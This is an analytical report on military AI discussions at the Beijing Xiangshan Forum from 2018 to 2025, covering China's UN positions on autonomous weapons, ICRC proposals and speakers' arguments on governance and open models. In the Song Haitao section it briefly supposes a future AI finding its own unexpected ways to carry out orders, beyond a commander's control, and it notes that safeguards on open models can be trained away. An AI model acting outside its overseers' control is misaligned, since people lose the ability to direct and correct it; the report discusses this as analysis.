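# AI and military security at the 12th Beijing Xiangshan Forum, September 2025

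## The forum and its AI discussions in 2023 and 2024

The Beijing Xiangshan Forum is China's main conference on defence and security. In most years, ministers, generals, former officials and scholars meet there for three days of speeches and debate. At the 12th forum, on 17–19 September 2025, they discussed military artificial intelligence (AI), which covers any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. These discussions took place in an expert dialogue on AI governance and in sessions on how technology changes war. China had spent years working out an official position on military AI, and speakers at the forum had argued about the subject since at least 2018.

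### What the forum is

The China Association for Military Science founded the forum in 2006, held it every two years at first, and made it annual in 2014. The association comes under the Academy of Military Science, a research institution of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The China Institute for International Strategic Studies became a second organiser in 2015. It also has links to the military, although the Jamestown Foundation's *The Xiangshan Forum and Emerging Themes in PRC Military Diplomacy*, a critical American account of the 2019 forum, lists it as a think tank affiliated with the Foreign Ministry. The organisers held no forum from 2020 to 2022 because of the pandemic.

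*XI. Xiangshan Fórum* (Szenes and P. Szabó, 2024), a report by two Hungarian academics who attended the 2024 forum, describes plenary sessions at which state leaders, politicians and military chiefs address all the participants, and smaller parallel sessions that form the academic part of the programme. The 2024 forum had eight parallel sessions, each on one subject and with two panels, and the two academics heard real arguments there, above all about the war in Ukraine. *US and China need semi-official line of contact to ease ties* (Wong and Wang) reports that at one of these sessions, in a packed seminar room, the Fudan University scholar Wu Xinbo proposed a joint committee of Chinese and American scholars, experts and former officials.

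Much of the audience comes from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to Ma (2024), in *Beijing forum accumulates momentum for global security*, an article in the state-run *Beijing Review*, the 2024 forum drew more than 1,800 participants, and over 60% of the representatives came from developing countries. Western governments tend to send officials below the rank of minister. According to Li (2024), in *China kicks off top security forum amid global tensions*, they reserve their ministers for the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, and China has long presented the Xiangshan Forum as its answer to that event.

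Delegates do not negotiate agreements at the forum. Wu Qian, the Defence Ministry's spokesman, called it "a good platform for contact and communication" in 2023, according to Chinese state media cited in *PLA spokesman urges US to build 'favorable atmosphere' for both militaries* (Zhao, 2023). Raymond Kuo of the American think tank RAND told Li in 2024 that military contacts between China and the United States served to clarify positions and red lines, and that neither side was trying to resolve the underlying tensions. The Jamestown Foundation is more critical and describes the event as a prominent part of China's security propaganda for foreign audiences. A remark about AI made at the forum binds no government and is better read as evidence of what the speaker, or the host, wants foreign officers to hear.

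### AI at the forum in 2018 and 2019

The forum was discussing AI well before 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare*, by Bertolotti, a member of the Italian delegation, describes a session on AI and the conduct of war held on 25 October 2018. Most speakers talked about military advantage. Major General Praveen Chandra Kharbanda, an Indian researcher, expected AI to speed up planning and make wargames more realistic, and robots to support troops more than replace them. Zafar Nawaz Jaspal, a Pakistani professor, thought AI's role would stay tactical for now. Leonid Konik, who ran a Russian company, concluded that whoever overlooks ethics will take the lead on the battlefield.

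Zeng Yi, an executive of the Chinese arms maker Norinco, made the boldest forecast. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which Gregory Allen wrote for the Center for a New American Security after four trips to China, quotes Zeng as telling the forum: "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." Zeng predicted that lethal autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human intervention, would be commonplace by 2025. He also thought that an "AI cluster" might come to dominate military command in place of people. A day earlier, Major General Ding Xiangrong, of the Central Military Commission's General Office, had said that China aimed to narrow the gap with the leading military powers by exploiting a revolution in information and "intelligent" technology. The Chinese military calls the result intelligentised warfare, in which AI and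 unmanned systems shape sensing, decisions and combat.

By 2019 some speakers were emphasising the dangers of military AI. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, argued that sending robots to fight in place of people would prevent casualties and so make war easier to start. Lora Saalman of the EastWest Institute, a think tank, added that a race for AI weapons could destabilise the world order. Huang reports both remarks in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*. The reported speeches are too few to establish a trend, but they show that speakers at the forum expressed both enthusiasm and worry about military AI from early on, and that PLA figures expressed each view.

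### China's position before September 2025

China's diplomacy is similarly two-sided. In April 2018, six months before Zeng's speech, China told the United Nations that it supported a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In the CNAS report, Allen called the accompanying definition "bizarrely narrow." He argued that so few weapons would meet it that the ban would be useless, and that China could earn credit for restraint while its companies developed and exported increasingly autonomous drones. He did not conclude that Chinese officials were insincere, noting that governments often lament an arms race while taking part in it.

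In August 2022 China restated its view in a working paper for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. It proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reproduces China's reasoning in a glossary of AI terms. The reasoning starts from the kill chain, the sequence of observing, judging, deciding and acting. A reconnaissance drone, for example, may be highly autonomous in observing and raise no humanitarian concern. China therefore argued that autonomy at some point in the chain need not lead to indiscriminate killing, and that a blanket ban could harm legitimate defence and even peaceful uses of the technology.

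The working paper lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: the weapon is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend it at any time and it can comply with international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought and requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, the category includes hardly any weapons that a military would want to build. Allen's objection to the 2018 definition applies almost as strongly here.

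China also addressed military AI beyond autonomous weapons. A position paper it submitted in 2021 under the same convention covered strategic security, military policy, law and ethics, technical safety, risk control and international cooperation. On 18 October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In *AI Safety in China #4*, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, called it China's most comprehensive document on international AI governance so far. Most of it concerns civilian AI. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists core components that include equal rights to develop AI, testing according to risk, a role for the United Nations and help for developing countries, but none that concern armed forces. On military AI, the initiative only calls on all countries, especially major powers,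 to be prudent and responsible in developing and using it.

Wu Qian gave a little more detail at a press conference on 30 November 2023, after media reports that China and the United States might agree to limit military AI. According to *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's record of his answer, he opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, and said weapon systems should always remain under human control.

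The fullest statement before the 2025 forum is a paper that China sent to the United Nations that year. General Assembly resolution 79/239, of December 2024, had invited governments to give their views on the opportunities and risks of military AI. China's reply, China's *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, rests on five principles:

- Prudence and responsibility: states may build up legitimate defences, but they, and major powers in particular, should not use AI to seek absolute military superiority or damage the legitimate security interests of others. They should avoid misjudgement and prevent an arms race.
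- A people-centred approach: human beings always bear final responsibility, and people must control the weapon systems concerned.
- AI for good: military AI should help to keep the peace, comply with international humanitarian law and reduce civilian casualties.
- Agile governance: governments should assess risks ahead of time, train personnel and limit proliferation, without obstructing innovation or peaceful use.
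- Multilateralism: the United Nations should play its part, and states should work towards a framework that has universal participation and broad consensus.

China adds practical proposals, including a system for assessing and testing risks, rules graded by type and level of risk, and national laws. The paper does not repeat the call to ban unacceptable weapons, and a government could endorse all five principles while changing very little about what it builds. Human control means that people, not machines, make decisions to use force and answer for them, but the paper does not explain what this would require of an officer with seconds to approve a target.

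The warning against absolute superiority probably refers to the United States. Two years earlier, the Chinese scholars Zhu and Su (2023) had made the underlying complaint openly. They argued in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, published by Tsinghua University, that the United States, European countries and other developed states use "soft rules", meaning non-binding norms of good practice, to build up their own advantage. That suspicion helps explain why China insists that rules be made at the United Nations, where no Western host drafts the text.

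### The 10th edition, October 2023

The forum returned after four years on 29–31 October 2023, under the theme "Common Security, Lasting Peace". Yang and Song count 99 official delegations, 19 defence ministers and 14 military chiefs in *Sun Tzu's Art of War Symposium at Beijing Xiangshan Forum*. China had no defence minister at the time because the government had just dismissed Li Shangfu, so Zhang Youxia, vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, gave the keynote speech, according to MERICS (2023), a German research institute on China. The titles of the four plenary sessions concerned great powers, developing countries, Asia-Pacific security and regional development, and none of the sessions was about AI.

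One session was on strengthening the international security governance of AI. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral body that promotes respect for international humanitarian law, was due to take part, and he set out his argument beforehand in an article. The ICRC published it as *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, and the state newspaper *China Daily* printed a version during the forum as *AI's use deserves a humanitarian view* (Davison, 2023).

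Davison wrote that AI could increase the dangers of autonomous weapons, add to the harm that cyber operations and information warfare do to civilians, and weaken human judgement in combat. He considered the possibility that AI might direct decisions on the use of nuclear weapons one of the most worrying ideas. He called for new law on autonomous weapons to be adopted quickly. On 5 October, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had jointly appealed to states to finish negotiating new rules by 2026.

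The ICRC wanted those rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose behaviour is unpredictable, such as weapons controlled by machine learning. It wanted strict limits on all others. Davison saw "parallels" between this approach and China's classes of unacceptable and acceptable weapons, and encouraged China to work harder for clear legal red lines.

The two schemes are parallel in structure, since both ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, but the ICRC would ban far more. Its proposal prohibits, for example, a drone that hunts for enemy soldiers by image recognition, even if its operator can call it back at any moment, because the drone targets people. Under the Chinese working paper, the ability to recall the drone is probably enough by itself to keep it out of the unacceptable class, and the drone becomes acceptable if it can also tell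 soldiers from civilians. Both schemes would allow but regulate a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. The disagreement thus covers the weapons that armies most want to field. Davison was a guest in Beijing and had an interest in winning China's support, so he had good reason to stress the common ground.

Davison seems to be the only speaker whom published accounts connect with the session, so it is unclear who answered him. Yang and Song name several participants in a seminar on Sun Tzu's *Art of War* but none in the AI discussion.

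Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American delegation in 2023. The Washington Times (2023) described her as a relatively low-level official for a meeting with so many senior officers. In 2019 the United States had sent Chad Sbragia, who ranked one level higher as a deputy assistant secretary of defence. He returned in 2023 as a private expert, according to *US delegation to attend global security forum in Beijing* (Jiang, 2023). Carras's presence still mattered to Beijing and Washington because China had frozen military exchanges after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Attention focused on whether the two militaries would start talking again, and AI was a side issue.

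The day after the forum closed, a Chinese vice-minister attended the AI Safety Summit in Britain, where China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, as Concordia AI reported.

### The 11th edition, September 2024

Szenes and P. Szabó's report is the clearest account of AI's place on the programme of 12–14 September 2024. One of the eight parallel sessions covered the use of epoch-making technologies. The organisers had also added six evening seminars, held from 19:30 to 21:00. One was on applications of AI, and the others covered maritime security, space, terrorism, modern war narratives and peacebuilding in Africa. It is hard to judge whether AI had become more or less prominent since 2023, because it had its own seminar, but in the evening and outside the main sessions.

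No published account seems to name the people who spoke on AI at either event. Szenes and P. Szabó spoke in other sessions, on European and north-east Asian security. AI barely came up in the plenary sessions. Gilles Carbonnier, the ICRC's vice-president, touched on it in one sentence of a speech about respect for the laws of war (Carbonnier 2024, *China*). He asked that any use of new means of warfare, "such as autonomous weapons", comply with international humanitarian law.

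The United States restored its representation to the 2019 level by sending Michael Chase, deputy assistant secretary of defence for China. Beijing presented the choice as a sign of "unprecedented focus" on the forum, but analysts told Li that earlier envoys had held similar ranks. Chase did not give a speech, but he talked informally with He Lei, a former vice-president of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who gave him a badge showing the Great Wall and an olive branch. Ma cites their meeting as an example of what the forum is for.

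The Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank, was more critical, calling many of the ideas presented general and naive (INSS 2024). It also complained that only a few former American officials and academics took part, mainly in the sessions on China–US relations, China and Africa, and AI. In other sessions, moderators and speakers could attack Washington's "warmongering policy" with nobody present to answer them.

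The AI discussion was one of the few places at the forum where Chinese participants faced Americans. Such encounters can produce substantive debate. In the session on China–US relations, Rick Waters, a former American diplomat, challenged Wu Xinbo over China's conduct at sea and its nuclear build-up, and INSS judged the exchange frank and fundamental. The AI discussion may have included a similar exchange, but this cannot be confirmed without named speakers or reported remarks.

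### Seoul and Lima

Two days before the 11th forum opened, China was among about 30 countries that did not endorse a non-binding "blueprint" for military AI at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul. The summit, held on 9–10 September 2024 with representatives of 96 countries, was the second on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), 61 countries endorsed the blueprint, which covers human oversight, risk assessment and compliance with international law. China and the United States had both signed a call to action at the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in 2023.

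China refused even though those aims are close to its own principles. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says observers suspect that China wants to avoid constraints as it tries to catch up with the United States while American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. The Foundation also suggests that Beijing prefers frameworks under the United Nations to ones it sees as Western-led. At the Seoul summit, Chinese representatives pointed to their own Global AI Governance Initiative. The second explanation fits what Zhu and Su had written about soft rules, but it can't be the only reason, because in 2023 China had signed both the Hague text and the Bletchley Declaration at meetings hosted by Western governments. Perhaps China refused the blueprint because it was more detailed than those texts.

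One of its points was that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. China accepted that idea two months later, when Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed for the first time that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, considered this a big victory for Biden after months in which China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks. The agreement addressed the worst danger that Davison had described before the 2023 forum. However, it was a statement by two leaders, one about to leave office, and it put no limit on AI in conventional weapons.

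## The 2025 programme and the dialogue on AI governance

The 12th forum met at the Beijing International Convention Center on 17–19 September 2025, two weeks after China's military parade for the 80th anniversary of victory in the Second World War. The anniversary shaped much of the programme and its theme, "Upholding International Order and Promoting Peaceful Development". *第十二届北京香山论坛直击全球安全热点*, from the armed forces' news site (China Military Online, 2025), lists four plenary sessions, on global security governance, trust and cooperation in the Asia-Pacific, the post-war order, and peace through regional dialogue. None was about AI, which speakers discussed in smaller events. This time, reporters recorded some of their names and arguments.

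### Who attended

The organisers announced about 1,800 registrations, including observers and journalists, with more than 100 countries, regions and international organisations confirmed. Counts that exclude some of these people are much lower. For 2024, Jiang (2024), in *Upcoming Beijing forum to focus on global security concerns*, reported just over 500 representatives, although Ma put total participation at more than 1,800. For 2023, *Analysis of the 10th Xiangshan Forum in Beijing* (2023) gives a total of 1,800 people but only a little over 700 delegates and observers. The total has therefore hardly changed over three editions, and comparing the 1,800 of 2025 with the 500 of 2024 would wrongly suggest growth.

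The number of senior guests was also steady. A week before the forum, Jiang (2025) reported in *Forum eyes world peace and stability* that 33 defence ministers or chiefs of staff had confirmed, the same total as in 2023, when there were 19 ministers and 14 military chiefs. The Defence Ministry later counted more than 40, but in a looser category, "ministerial representatives and military chiefs".

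The United States lowered its representation in 2025. The Pentagon had sent Michael Chase, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, in 2024, but this time it sent the defence attaché from its Beijing embassy, which American officials called an appropriate level, according to Chinascope's *Commentary on China’s Xiangshan Forum* (2025). Morris and Gao (2025) note in *PLA Watch*, an Asia Society newsletter, that American allies also sent attachés. The lower rank had a precedent, since an attaché had led the American delegation in the forum's early years, as the state newspaper Global Times (2025) had noted in May. The two countries had also been in contact at a higher level, with their defence chiefs holding their first video call about a week before the forum. Still, the Pentagon had no policy official of Chase's rank in Beijing to answer Chinese proposals on AI.

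Before the event, Anushka Saxena, an analyst who follows the PLA, told StratNewsGlobal in *China Hosts Xiangshan Forum Amid PLA Turmoil* that the forum lacked "youth groups or international organisations". Saxena was wrong about international organisations, since the confirmed guests included the ICRC's vice-president, the head of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and a UN under-secretary-general. The claim about youth groups was also mostly wrong. *Beijing to host high-level global security conference in September* (Jiang, 2025) had reported plans three weeks earlier for a seminar for young officers and scholars, which took place on 17 September and dealt with wartime memories and peace today. However, the 2025 announcements do not mention the second youth event held in 2024, a salon for young scholars linked to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

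### AI on the programme

AI, or technology more broadly, had a place in five events:

- 17 September: a "high-end interview" on the application and regulation of emerging technologies.
- 17 September, afternoon: a dialogue of Chinese and foreign experts, "AI Technology Development and Governance".
- 17 September: a seminar on technological innovation and the evolution of warfare.
- 18 September: a parallel session on how changing forms of war affect international security.
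- 18 or 19 September: a parallel session on governing emerging technology.

The two parallel sessions are easy to confuse because both concerned new technology, but China Military Online lists them as separate topics, the fifth and sixth of eight. The list appears to follow the order of the sessions, because its first topic, the victory in the Second World War and the international order, matches the title of the first session in a Peking University account, *IISS President Prof. Yu Tiejun Attends the 12th Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Li, 2025).

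The experts' dialogue on AI can also be confused with the forum's "High-end Dialogues", a separate format that the state broadcaster reported as new in CGTN's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum introduces 'High-end Dialogues' with global experts* (2025). China Military Online lists the two formats separately, as does Wu (2025) in the *Global Times* article *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens to facilitate dialogue*. The "High-end Dialogues" were interviews with prominent guests, such as the one in which Wu Xinbo and the former American official Chad Sbragia discussed relations between their countries. *Prof. Wu Xinbo Attends the 12th Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2025), from Fudan University's Center for American Studies, calls this format "High-end Interviews". It was not new in 2025, since China's Ministry of National Defense had announced both high-end interviews and a leading experts' dialogue for 2024.

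Jiang, a Fudan University scholar, spoke about AI governance outside the programme on 18 September, in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua about the BRICS group of emerging economies (Jiang, 2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | Common Security, Lasting Peace | Promoting Peace for a Shared Future | Upholding International Order and Promoting Peaceful Development |
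| Place of AI | One session on the international security governance of AI | Parallel session on epoch-making technologies; evening seminar on applications of AI | Experts' dialogue on AI; interview on emerging technologies; seminar on technology and warfare; two parallel sessions |
| Known speakers on AI | Neil Davison, ICRC (announced) | None | Chen Zhimin, Song Haitao, Lampros Stergioulas and Shekhar Sinha on governance; You Guangrong, among others, on warfare |
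| Head of US delegation | Cynthia Carras, principal director for China | Michael Chase, deputy assistant secretary of defence | Defence attaché at the Beijing embassy |

AI was already a prominent subject before 2025. CGTN's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2023) mentioned AI technology in its headline, and Li mentioned the future of AI among the topics of 2024. The clearest change in 2025 is that the record contains more events and many more names, which may partly reflect better press coverage. The organisers also gave AI more space in the programme, and for 2026 China's Ministry of National Defense announced a session specifically on the risks and control of military uses of emerging technology.

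### Chen Zhimin on what is wrong with AI governance

Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a featured address at the experts' dialogue. He is also executive director of the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2025), which published a summary of the speech. Chen grouped the difficulties under technology, development and governance.

On technology, Chen separated flaws inside AI models from the harms of misuse. A flawed model can do damage even when its user means well. Its developers may be unable to explain how it reaches an answer (the "black box" problem), or they may have trained it on biased data. Misuse includes fraud committed with deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or sound, and it can do harm even when the model works perfectly. The distinction is useful because testing may catch a flaw but will not stop a criminal. The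 examples that reporters recorded from Chen were all civilian, but the distinction also applies to war. A targeting system might mistake a bus for a troop carrier, or a commander might misuse an accurate system by aiming it at a bus.

On development, Chen said that a few rich countries and companies monopolise the core technologies. Poorer countries often lack the necessary infrastructure and depend on foreign suppliers. According to Jiang (2025), in the *China Daily* article *Experts call for cooperation on tech upgrades*, Chen also complained that the leading countries and companies restrict access to technology for geopolitical and economic reasons. He was probably thinking of American export controls on advanced chips, which limit China's access at least as much as Africa's, so speaking for the Global South on this point also serves a Chinese interest.

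The third difficulty Chen described was fragmentation. Many international bodies and governments are writing rules for AI, with different priorities and incompatible standards. *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance* (Li, 2025) reports his argument that the imbalance in technology also leaves the Global South with little influence on those rules. He said China wanted the United Nations to take the leading role. That would include poorer countries, which groups of rich states often leave out. But China contributed to the fragmentation a year earlier, when it declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI.

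Two foreign participants supported cooperation in more general terms. Shekhar Kumar Sinha, who chairs the trustees of the India Foundation, a think tank, said that no country could deal with AI alone. Lampros Stergioulas, a professor of data science at The Hague University of Applied Sciences, wanted more cooperation on technology and more education in AI for the Global South. He holds a UNESCO chair, which is a university post, and was not speaking for the United Nations. *China Daily* quotes both men alongside Chen and Song without saying at which event they spoke. It reports no disagreement among the four, but someone may have challenged the Chinese speakers without the newspaper reporting it.

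### Song Haitao on military AI and "super AI"

Song Haitao came closer to the forum's military business. In *China Daily*, Li called him dean of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, while Jiang, writing in November, called him president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Li was right. Saxena (2025), in *Worldview Weekly*, also places him at the institute, in a summary of interviews that the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* conducted with speakers from the dialogue. Zhou Bowen headed the laboratory both before and after the forum. Cui, Shen and Chen (2025), in *共同推进人工智能发展和治理*, name him as its director at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, as does the China Development Research Foundation (2026), in *人工智能产业化应用专题研讨会*, in March 2026. The error matters because the laboratory is one of China's leading developers of AI models, and a forecast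 from its president would carry more weight.

Song began by asking where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. According to Jiang, he described AI progressing from "weak AI", which perceives and stores data, to "strong AI", such as driverless vehicles and intelligent robots, and then to "super AI", which would definitely produce "new independent consciousness and more autonomous innovation".

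Song's terms are unusual, since researchers generally count a driverless car as weak or narrow AI because it does one kind of task. More importantly, the forecast joins two claims, about innovation and consciousness, that need separate evidence. A machine might devise new methods without having any experiences, and no report gives Song's reasons for expecting consciousness. The claim about innovation is more worrying for military purposes, because a commander would find it hard to control a system that finds its own unexpected ways of carrying out an order, whether or not it was conscious.

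Song's best-known remark concerns a "basic consensus" on governing military AI, but reports of it differ, possibly because of translation. In Jiang's article, Song said that global governance of military AI *must be* a basic consensus and should take place under the United Nations. Saxena also has "should be", while Li quotes Song as saying that governance *has become* a "fundamental consensus". A call for consensus would fit China's submission to the United Nations earlier that year. Consensus already exists only in a limited sense. Most governments say that military AI needs rules, but they disagree about which weapons to ban and where to negotiate, and they split over the Seoul blueprint.

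In the same interview, Song praised AI's capacity for "precise, all-domain situational awareness", which he said offered powerful technological support. He could have meant support for monitoring a future agreement, but armies also want AI for situational awareness, so the remark can be read as an argument for either restraint or adoption.

### Open models as a remedy

Chen proposed open-source AI as a response to the development gap. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers the model acquired in training, so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. He cited DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. He argued that such cheap, capable models make AI easier to adopt, which spreads the technology faster and narrows the gap between rich and poor countries. He contrasted this approach with that of "some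 United States tech companies" and pointed to a Chinese proposal for international cooperation on open-source AI. Stergioulas also favoured open source, because it lets people share work across borders.

A health ministry in a poor country can run an open model without sending patients' records abroad, and local engineers can train it further in a language that foreign companies neglect. Bill Thomas, the global chairman of the accounting firm KPMG, made a similar case at a Beijing conference in March 2025 (China Development Research Foundation, 2025, *人工智能普惠包容发展专题研讨会*). He said that open models had greatly lowered the barrier to using AI, but that about a third of the world's people were still offline, and he called for investment in networks, renewable energy and data centres.

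Free model weights are of limited use to a country without the machines to run them. The full version of R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several expensive chips. Smaller versions run on ordinary computers but are less capable. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, also supports open source, but she told the same annual conference a year later that skills, data and computing power were concentrated in a few countries and companies (China Development Research Foundation, *人工智能治理*, 2026).

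Chen's centre asked for more than he did in his speech. Yao and colleagues (2026), in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, found that AI was still developing very unevenly. They wanted international cooperation to provide local computing power, data governance, trained people, safety testing and models for languages with little digital text, without creating new dependence. R1 could also create dependence. A country can keep its copy indefinitely, but DeepSeek did not publish the training data, and few governments could afford to build a successor. The rest would have to wait for DeepSeek or another developer to release one for free. Open models also come from outside China. Meta had been releasing the weights of its Llama models for two years, and OpenAI had published two open models the month before the forum.

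Open weights can partly remedy the development gap, but they help much less with military AI. They allow outside researchers to look for flaws, which is an advantage over closed models. However, an army that retrains an open model on secret data will not publish the result. Even with full access to the weights, an investigator might be unable to tell why the model classified a particular vehicle as a target.

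Misuse is harder still to address because a developer cannot recall a published model or see who is running it, and users can strip out its safeguards with further training. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations, China asks governments to limit the proliferation of military AI, which open release makes more difficult. Chinese officials could reply that general-purpose models are civilian products and that the same submission protects peaceful uses. But that reply depends on a clear line between civilian and military technology, and You Guangrong of the PLA's Academy of Military Science told the forum's seminar on warfare that AI-powered equipment was blurring it.

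Openness also does not change the legal duties of an officer who uses a model's output to approve a strike. In July 2025 the ICRC and Tsinghua University gathered Chinese, European and American experts in Beijing to discuss AI in armed conflict, and the ICRC's *China* (2025) reports that they were concerned with the need for effective legal regulation.

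## What speakers said in 2025 about AI in war

China's military parade of 3 September 2025 was its largest ever, according to the Center for China Analysis' *China's Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout*. The PLA displayed strike drones, uncrewed boats and "robotic wolves" that can hunt down enemy soldiers, the news site Semafor reported in *China military parade shows off AI weaponry* (2025). One analyst quoted there argued that China was very comfortable putting AI in the kill chain, unlike some other countries. When the forum opened, foreign journalists were asking what China intended to do with its new weapons, and the *Global Times* asked a Chinese military expert to respond.

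The parade showed that the PLA wants uncrewed weapons in large numbers, but not how much human control it means to keep over them. A robotic wolf looks the same to spectators whether a soldier steers it by radio and fires its gun or its software picks the targets.

### Zhu Qichao's case for a Chinese lead

Zhu Qichao, who directs a defence technology think tank at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, gave the fullest argument for military AI that any reporter recorded at the forum. He made it in a *Global Times* interview after attending the 18 September parallel session on how changing forms of war affect international security, so the panellists had no chance to answer it.

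Zhu began with cost, saying that armies' frequent, large-scale use of drones is changing the costs and benefits of fighting and the logic of winning. If a defender uses a $100,000 missile to shoot down each $1,000 drone, it spends a hundred times as much as the attacker even if every missile hits, and will probably run out first. Defenders can avoid this with cheaper shots, which is the appeal of the laser and microwave weapons in the parade. A PLA officer told CGTN that the microwave weapons could disable single drones or swarms over a wide area.

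Zhu expected military uses of AI to spread quickly to every domain of war: land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the "cognitive" domain (what people believe and how they decide). He said even robot fish and mosquitoes were gaining military value. Because AI is cheap, easy to adopt and quick to spread, he expected nearly all countries to acquire uncrewed or intelligent weapons. He argued that the PLA must therefore adapt or be eliminated by history, and that it must also lead. In his view, better weapons would help it win future wars, deter attackers and perhaps "subdue the enemy without fighting", the ideal of the ancient strategist Sun Tzu.

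The spread of these weapons gives China good reason to acquire some and learn to defend against them, but less reason to lead in developing them. If AI spreads as easily as Zhu says, rivals will soon copy whatever the leader invents, and the leader will have paid for a short advantage.

Zheng Yongnian, dean of public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, said by contrast that a few countries control AI because it is so expensive. Speaking on 18 September, probably at the same session, he added that many small countries cannot afford to develop it, so its use is deepening the inequality between large and small states.

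Zhu and Zheng may have been talking about different things. A small army can buy cheap drones and install free software that recognises vehicles, but very few states can train the most capable models or build the satellites, data links and computing centres that would let thousands of drones fight together. If this is right, a lead in military AI could last, but it would belong to the rich states Zheng was worried about, including China. Small states would have the weapons but depend on a supplier to keep them up to date.

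Zhu called such worries understandable. He blamed unnamed countries that wage "chip wars" and "algorithm wars" and keep the best technology for themselves. He promised that China would share the benefits of AI with the Global South. But sharing civilian technology would do little to narrow the gap in military AI, where Zhu had just argued that China should be ahead.

### Can a lead be defensive?

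Zhu also assured readers that China's defence policy is defensive. He said China would never start a war or bully the weak, even with the most advanced intelligent weapons in the world. He cited the position paper on military AI that China gave the United Nations in 2021. He said outsiders who doubted China's intentions either were pretending not to know better or had ulterior motives.

Other PLA speakers made similar arguments. Zhang Chi, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, said in an interview summarised by Saxena that a country's defence policy matters even more than its weapons when others judge its military development. Defence Minister Dong Jun told the opening ceremony that a stronger Chinese military would have more power to curb wars, according to Jiang (2025), in *Minister calls for stronger efforts to defend peace*.

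Zhu's two claims are compatible, because a country can build the best weapons in the world and never attack anyone. But its rivals cannot see its intentions, and its government can change policy in a day while the weapons last for decades, so cautious planners abroad prepare for what the weapons could do. They build more of their own, which planners in the first country take as proof that they were right to arm. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

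AI probably makes the dilemma worse, because foreign analysts can count ships and missile silos in satellite photographs but cannot see whether a software update has enabled existing drones to attack as a swarm. Some foreign ignorance about China's military is real, although Zhu allowed only for pretended ignorance. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that some Western countries had sent delegates to learn more about China's military build-up and its opaque military leadership.

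The two sides also disagree about what counts as defence. Dong said in the same speech that the PLA was ready at all times to thwart outside military interference over Taiwan. China would call this defensive because it regards Taiwan as its own territory. An American planner would notice that a force able to keep the United States away could also coerce Taiwan, and that "subduing the enemy without fighting" fits coercion as well as deterrence.

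China's 2025 submission to the United Nations rejects the use of AI to seek absolute military superiority, but it does not specify how large a lead may be, so it does not settle whether the lead Zhu argues for is acceptable. Zhu could fairly answer that a lead is less than absolute superiority. But the United States could equally argue that nearly everyone will have these weapons, so America must lead in order to deter attack. Every major power could use this argument, so it gives none of them a reason to stop. Chinese officials would probably call the American version a search for superiority. Dong himself condemned "an obsession with absolute superiority in military strength", which Laurie Chen took to be one of several veiled criticisms of the United States.

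Zhu's case also conflicts with a warning from the retired PLA general Yao Yunzhu, who said at the 2019 forum, according to Huang, that robots could make war easier to start. Deterrence depends on an attacker expecting heavy losses, so it weakens if machines do the fighting and the attacker loses fewer soldiers. A Chinese lead might still deter a weaker opponent, but Zhu did not explain why the same weapons would not make whoever held them more willing to attack.

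### Safe innovation and the civilian-military line

Some foreign guests accepted the Chinese assurance, and Li reports remarks by two of them. At the 17 September seminar on technological innovation and the evolution of warfare, Ahmed Saeed, president of Pakistan's National Institute of Maritime Affairs, said the parade had shown China's progress in emerging technologies but called Chinese forces "inherently non-aggressive and non-interventionist". Stepan Grigoryan, who heads a research centre in Armenia, said China had grown stronger quickly without fighting wars abroad.

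Grigoryan had the better evidence, since China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. A peaceful record is some guide to a country's future conduct, but a weaker one if its capabilities have changed. Saeed's endorsement is less informative because Pakistan is China's largest arms customer and gets 80% of its imported weapons from China, according to Morris and Gao.

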